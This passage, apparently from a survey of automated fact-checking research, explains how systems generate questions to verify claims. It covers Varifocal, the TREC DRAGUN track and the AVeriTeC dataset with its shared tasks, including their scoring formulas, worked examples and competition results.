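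An example in Setty and Setty's paper shows the difference. The claim is that Nancy Pelosi bought $1.25 million of Tesla shares one day before Joe Biden signed an order on electric vehicles for the federal government. The human-written questions ask whether she bought the stock, whether the order covers all federal vehicles, and whether the purchases were insider trading. Mistral's three questions cover the purchase, its date and the order, but not insider trading, although suspicion of it is probably why people shared the claim.

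Chen and colleagues found the same weakness in the models they trained. Given only the claim, a model recovered 74% of the annotators' literal questions but just 18% of the implied ones. When it could also read the fact-checkers' explanation, those figures rose to 95% and 50%. Missing information therefore explains much, but not all, of the difficulty.

These results complicate the criticism of the gold questions in QABriefs. Ousidhoum and colleagues treat knowledge from the fact-checking article as a source of irrelevant questions, while Chen and colleagues use it to identify questions that matter. The two views are compatible if a question can draw on outside knowledge without assuming the verdict or confusing a reader who lacks that knowledge. "Were the stock purchases improper insider trading?" meets that standard, but the question about coffee bags does not. A system given only the claim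 will have difficulty generating either kind of question, so Varifocal avoids some bad questions but also misses some good ones.

### Judging a whole set of questions

Ousidhoum and colleagues rated questions individually, which they acknowledge as the other main limitation. Their guidelines mention a second stage in which raters would assess the whole set, but the paper reports no results from it.

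The 2025 DRAGUN competition scored sets of questions. It was part of TREC, a series of evaluations of search technology run with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In Zhang, Smucker and Clarke's *Overview of the TREC 2025 DRAGUN Track*, the organisers describe giving systems 30 news articles. For each one, systems had to write ten questions, ranked by importance, that a careful reader should investigate before trusting the article. The task is broader than checking one claim because it includes asking who published the article and what their motives might be.

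Three assessors researched each article on the web, sometimes for several hours, and wrote the questions they considered important, with short answers. One of them merged the three lists into a *rubric* of up to ten questions. Each question had a weight of 4 if readers had to know the answer, 2 if it was good to know and 1 if it was merely nice to know. In Zhang, Smucker and Clarke (2026), *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems*, the score for an article is

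$$S = \frac{\sum_{q \in Q} w_q \max_{p \in P} g(q,p)}{\sum_{q \in Q} w_q}$$

where *Q* is the set of rubric questions, *P* is the system's set of questions and *w*<sub>q</sub> is the weight of a rubric question. The similarity *g* is 1 if the answers to the two questions would give a reader effectively the same information, 0.5 if the information would be slightly different, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a rubric has three questions with weights of 4, 2 and 1. A system that matches the first fully, misses the second and half-matches the third scores (4 + 0 + 0.5) / 7, or about 0.64.

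Asking the same thing twice does not raise the score, so a system has to cover different points with its ten questions. The formula does not use the order of the questions, even though systems had to rank them.

Ten teams submitted 37 sets of results, including some from the organisers. The best average score was 0.354, from the organisers' test of Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial research tool. The next best team scored 0.307 using GPT-5 with a simple prompt. A longer prompt that took the model through the task step by step scored 0.294. The differences between the top five results were not statistically significant.

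Zhang and colleagues also calculated the score a system would have got by choosing the best match for each rubric question from all the submissions. This combined score was high for most articles, and it would have needed no more than ten questions per article. The 2025 systems could evidently generate many of the right questions, but no single system chose them reliably. Some matches may be lucky, since there were hundreds of questions to choose from, but the result suggests that generating many candidates, as Varifocal does, is only useful with a good way of choosing among them.

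Varifocal did not take part in DRAGUN, but one team, Faisal and Chowdhury, cited it as earlier work in *A LangChain-Based Framework for Investigative Question Generation Using Large Language Models*. They generated questions with a large language model and removed those with very similar embeddings, which can catch repeated meanings that Varifocal's word-overlap filter would miss. Their best result was 0.215, twelfth of the 37. They report that the questions became more repetitive without their re-ranking step, but they did not compare their system with Varifocal.

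DRAGUN's assessors could miss matches because they compared each rubric question with only one or two of a system's ten, chosen by two language models. The organisers later removed compound questions, so a system could lose credit even if it had another suitable question. The rubrics also give weight to background that readers need more when deciding whether to trust a publication than when checking a single claim. "What is The Verge?" carries the top weight for an article on that site, whereas in the Varifocal guidelines "What is the United Nations?" is only weakly informative for a claim about an international body "akin to the United Nations".

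## Question-answer pairs as evidence in AVeriTeC

The people who rated Varifocal's questions had to guess how useful the answers would be. In the AVeriTeC dataset (Schlichtkrull et al., 2023), questions come with answers, and a claim's questions and answers must together be enough to reach a verdict. The dataset contains 4,568 claims from articles by 50 fact-checking organisations, with an average of 2.6 questions per claim. *FZI-WIM at AVeriTeC Shared Task* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2024) reproduces one record, which is shortened and partly reworded here.

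| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Donald Trump has kept his promises to voters. |
| Metadata | Date: 24 August 2020. Speaker: none. |
| Question 1 | What promises did Donald Trump make to voters? |
| Answer 1 | More than 280 in the 2016 campaign, many of them contradictory. The answer also lists six that he had not fulfilled by 2020. |
| Question 2 | Did he fulfil any of these? |
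| Answer 2 | Yes. |
| Question 3 | Has he kept his campaign promises? |
| Answer 3 | He has kept only a few. |
| Verdict | Conflicting evidence/cherry-picking |
| Justification | The pairs show promises kept and not kept, and the claim does not say that he kept them all. |

Annotators must link every answer to a web page. They found no answer for 4% of questions and marked these unanswerable. A question can have several answers if sources disagree, and it can build on an earlier question. Besides the claim's speaker and date, the metadata can include its publisher and the most relevant location.

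AVeriTeC's possible verdicts are "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". The last covers both disagreement between sources and claims that are technically true but misleading because they leave out context.

### Reaching a verdict from the pairs alone

Schlichtkrull and colleagues hired annotators through the company Appen. One annotator took the main claim from a fact-checking article and added any context it needed. A question writer then read the article, turned the fact-checker's steps into questions, answered them from the web and chose a verdict. The article did not count as a source, and the search bar returned only pages published before the claim.

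Next, a checker who had not read the article chose a verdict and wrote the justification using only the claim and the pairs. If the checker and the question writer disagreed, two new annotators repeated both steps. If the new annotators also disagreed, the claim was dropped. About a quarter of the claims in the final dataset needed the second round.

This check gives the questions a larger role than in QABriefs, where they provided background for readers but did not have to be enough to reach a verdict. In AVeriTeC, the pairs must contain the reasons for the verdict, as Vlachos had proposed in his plan for the grant.

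However, the check only shows that two people drew the same conclusion, not that they were right, and neither had to agree with the professional. The checker could also use common sense. For example, if a claim says that half of a group had been vaccinated by 1 February, and the evidence gives 33% for 31 January, the justification can be that such a jump in one day is unlikely.

An answer can also reveal the conclusion. The third question about Trump's promises nearly repeats the claim, and its answer is almost enough to judge the claim without the other two. Around 6% of answers in the development set came from fact-checking sites, mostly because another organisation had already checked the claim.

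Schlichtkrull and colleagues had other annotators write new questions and answers for 100 claims to see how reproducible the verdicts were. Free-marginal kappa was 0.619, meaning the verdicts matched about 71% of the time.

### What AVeriTeC takes from Varifocal

AVeriTeC came from the same Cambridge group as Varifocal but borrows little from the earlier paper. Schlichtkrull and colleagues cite Varifocal's finding that claims can depend on context, and for that reason they had annotators rewrite claims to stand alone. They also use the same measure of agreement, free-marginal kappa.

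Rewriting the claims solves only part of the problem. The question writers still worked from the article, so they could ask about things not suggested by the claim. The checker might notice a question that made no sense, but had no reason to reject one just because a system could never have predicted it from the claim.

AVeriTeC uses BLOOM, an open language model, rather than Varifocal to generate questions in its baseline, a simple system for others to improve on. The baseline finds the ten training claims most similar to the new claim and gives BLOOM their questions as examples. BLOOM then writes questions about the new claim, which the baseline uses as extra search queries.

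Schlichtkrull and colleagues also tried BART, which Varifocal uses, and Vicuna, a newer and larger model than BLOOM. BLOOM did best, and they believe this was mainly because its questions covered a wider range of topics and so brought back more varied pages. Focal points are meant to provide this variety, but the study did not test them.

After searching, the baseline has BLOOM write a new question for each promising sentence it found, then keeps the three best question-answer pairs. This is answer-aware question generation. It was unsuitable for a checker with only a claim, but it works here because the search has supplied the answers.

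### Scoring evidence against a reference

To score a system, Schlichtkrull and colleagues compare its questions and answers with the annotators', using METEOR to measure how similar their wording is. They match the two sets one to one in whichever way gives the highest total:

$$u = \frac{1}{|R|}\max_{M}\sum_{(g,r)\in M} f(g,r)$$

Here |*R*| is the number of references and *f* is the METEOR similarity. *M* is a set of matches, each between a generated item *g* and a reference *r*, with no item matched more than once. The calculation runs once on the questions alone and once on the questions joined to their answers.

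Suppose a system generates three questions for a claim with two reference questions. The similarities below are invented, and bold marks the best matching.

| Generated question | Reference 1 | Reference 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *g*₁ | 0.6 | **0.5** |
| *g*₂ | **0.5** | 0.1 |
| *g*₃ | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The total is 1.0, so the score is 1.0 / 2 = 0.5. A greedy method that began with the highest similarity would match *g*₁ with the first reference, leaving only 0.1 for the second and giving a score of 0.35. The unmatched *g*₃ does not lower the score, because Schlichtkrull and colleagues did not want to penalise extra questions that might be relevant. But they limit systems to ten pairs per claim.

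But this also rewards repetition. If the system submitted *g*₁ twice, the copies could match both references and raise the score to 0.55. Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024) confirmed this effect in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, their account of a competition based on the dataset. Adding two copies of every question raised the baseline's score for pairs by 2 points.

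The main measure, the AVeriTeC score, is the share of claims for which the verdict is correct and the question-answer pairs score at least 0.25. People would often miss that cutoff. Schlichtkrull and colleagues compared two sets of human annotations for the same 100 claims, and the average score was only 0.28 for questions and 0.22 for pairs. The annotators had often used different sources to reach the same verdict or worded equivalent questions differently. For South Africa's alcohol consumption, one annotator asked where the country ranked in Africa, while another asked for the average consumption per person.

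A low score is therefore weak evidence that a question is bad, and a system that scores higher than a person doesn't necessarily ask better questions. In the 2024 competition, the best question score was 0.49, compared with 0.28 for people, but systems could submit ten questions, while people usually wrote two or three. Liu and colleagues raised their question score from 0.28 to 0.40 by generating three sets of questions for each claim instead of one.

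### Whether questions help to find evidence

The score measures resemblance, so it can't show whether searching with a question finds evidence. To check this, Schlichtkrull and colleagues examined the search results for 20 claims by hand. Searches using the claim and the baseline's questions found useful evidence in nine cases. They write that gold questions would have found correct evidence in "16/20 of these cases", but it is unclear whether they mean 16 of all 20 claims.

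Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025), in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, confirm that they do. They also report that, for the same 20 claims, searching with the claim alone found complete evidence for six, while a much longer list of queries, some based on the gold answers, found it for 19.

Going from six claims to nine is a small gain in such a small sample. The gap between nine and 16 is larger, but the people who wrote the gold questions had read the fact-check and followed its links. Their questions show how much a well-informed query can help, and a system that starts from the claim couldn't be expected to match them.

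Setty and Setty, whose best machine-generated questions led to better verdicts than human ones, also tested searching for the claim alone. Overall accuracy was similar, at 61% for the claim alone and 64% with the best questions, but the F1 score for false claims rose from 0.24 with the claim alone to 0.50 with human questions and 0.55 with the best machine-generated ones. This fits Vlachos's argument that questions are better at finding evidence against a claim. The F1 score for true claims fell slightly, from 0.74 to 0.70, so some of that gain may come from the system calling more claims false.

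Verdicts have also become a less reliable test of evidence as models have improved. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports a test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 AVeriTeC claims. With no evidence, the model gave the right verdict for 81.0% of them. Gold evidence raised this to 87.3%, while evidence from a simple word-matching search lowered it to 38.1%. The model may have seen many of these claims, or articles about them, during training. A correct verdict is therefore weak evidence that a system asked good questions, though the 38.1% result shows that poor evidence can greatly reduce accuracy.

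### The competitions and a new evidence score

The 2024 competition attracted 21 teams. The winner had an AVeriTeC score of 63%, compared with 11% for the baseline. The organisers gave teams a *knowledge store* of about 955 web documents per claim so that they wouldn't have to pay for a commercial search engine. Many of the top teams reported that generating questions, rather than searching for the claim itself, was essential for finding good evidence.

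The organisers also had people rate 278 samples of the systems' evidence. The METEOR-based score had almost no correlation with the raters' judgements of how much of the reference evidence a system had covered (0.005, where 1 would be a perfect match in ranking). One system's evidence contradicted the reference figures but scored well because the wording was similar.

For 2025, Akhtar and colleagues replaced METEOR with Ev2R, which uses a language model to split evidence into small factual statements. The score is the proportion of reference facts that the system's evidence supports:

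$$s = \frac{1}{|A_E|} \sum_{a \in A_E} I[a \text{ supported by } \hat{E}]$$

*A*<sub>E</sub> is the set of facts in the reference evidence, *Ê* is the system's evidence, and *I* is 1 if the system's evidence supports the fact and 0 if not. If the system's evidence supports three of five facts, the score is 0.6. A correct verdict counts only if this score is above 0.5.

The correlation with human ratings of coverage rose to 0.40. Ev2R can recognise the same fact in different words, but it still compares all evidence with one set of references. For example, South Africa's average consumption in litres does not support the statement that the country ranked ninth in Africa, so a system that found the average instead of the ranking could still lose credit.

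The 2025 winner, from the Czech Technical University, scored 33.17%. This is not directly comparable with earlier scores, because the competition used new claims and a new evidence score. Teams also had to use openly available models that could run on a single graphics processor, and average no more than a minute per claim. The winning system scored 0.20 for its questions, below the baseline's 0.27, so a system could win without closely matching the annotators' questions.

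In 2026 the competition moved to claims that combine text with images, using the AVerImaTeC dataset. In *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) report a winning score of 0.5455 and a baseline of 0.1136. These figures are not comparable with the earlier ones either, because the task is different and the evidence cutoff is 0.3. The organisers still cite Ousidhoum and colleagues on claims that lack the information needed to check them.

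The pairs matter less in this version, however. Annotators still recorded evidence as questions and answers, but the organisers converted the pairs into statements for scoring, and the question score does not affect the ranking. *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026), which describes the third-placed system, calls question-answer pairs a "legacy evidence format". In an experiment, having the model write statements directly, rather than joining each question to its answer, raised the evidence score by 2%.

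### Asking before or after the search

Varifocal generates questions so that somebody can search for the answers. Several of the best AVeriTeC systems instead retrieve evidence before writing questions. The 2025 winner searches for the claim itself, then has a language model write questions, answers and a verdict from the results. The runner-up also retrieves evidence first. *VILLAIN at AVerImaTeC* (Jung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar order in the system that won the image-text competition. That system writes reports on the evidence, then turns them into question-answer pairs.

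These results don't show that questions are unnecessary for finding evidence, because the organisers built the knowledge stores with queries based on the gold questions and answers, and added the annotators' sources. A system that searches such a store using only the claim therefore still benefits from the gold questions. Searching the open web with the claim alone found complete evidence for only six of the 20 claims.

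*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches more directly, using a small open model. One version searched once for the claim, while another planned up to three questions before searching and could then ask follow-up questions. On 100 AVeriTeC claims, with only the annotators' pairs to search, the single search was 65% accurate and the planned questions were 64% accurate. Planning also needed about four times as many calls to the model. Searching for the claim already found nearly everything in these tiny collections, so planning could add little.

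When the researchers switched to the full collections of web pages, accuracy fell sharply and planning questions still gave no clear gain. They acknowledge that the study could easily have missed a modest gain. Labelling every claim "refuted" would have scored 66% on this sample, so accuracy is a crude way to compare the methods.

Questions written after the search can still organise the evidence for a reader and for the model that chooses the verdict. Cao and colleagues leave open whether this step is worthwhile. The second-placed team in 2026 found that removing its question-answering step saved a lot of computing time and barely affected performance.

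The order also matters to human fact-checkers. A question written to fit a passage always has an answer, so a list of such questions can't show what somebody looked for and failed to find. Fact-checkers told Warren and colleagues that they wanted a tool to show this.

### Training models to ask useful questions

Some newer systems learn to ask questions through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and receives rewards for good ones. In *From Verdict to Process*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) trained models on AVeriTeC to write questions, search the knowledge store and give a verdict. They rewarded the models for correct verdicts and for questions and answers that resembled the gold ones.

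Without the rewards for resemblance, verdict accuracy fell by about 4 to 7 points, depending on the model. This somewhat supports Varifocal's assumption that human questions are a good target, at least when a model also learns from its verdicts. The AVeriTeC score fell further, by 7 to 17 points, but this drop is less informative because the score and the rewards both use METEOR.

Roy Dipta and colleagues test whether each question affects the verdict instead of rewarding resemblance to human questions. They also reward questions when another model can reach the right verdict from the claim and the answers alone, which is close to what AVeriTeC's human checkers are asked to do. Removing this second reward lowered average accuracy from 69.8% to 65.9% on two datasets unlike the training data.

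They also had a model rate how relevant each question was. It gave almost every question about 0.9, including some that led to the wrong verdict. People may be better judges than that model, but the result is a reason for caution about Varifocal's informativeness ratings. DecomposeRL has a different limitation, because it learns to generate questions about a document it is given in advance. Such questions may not work well for finding the document.
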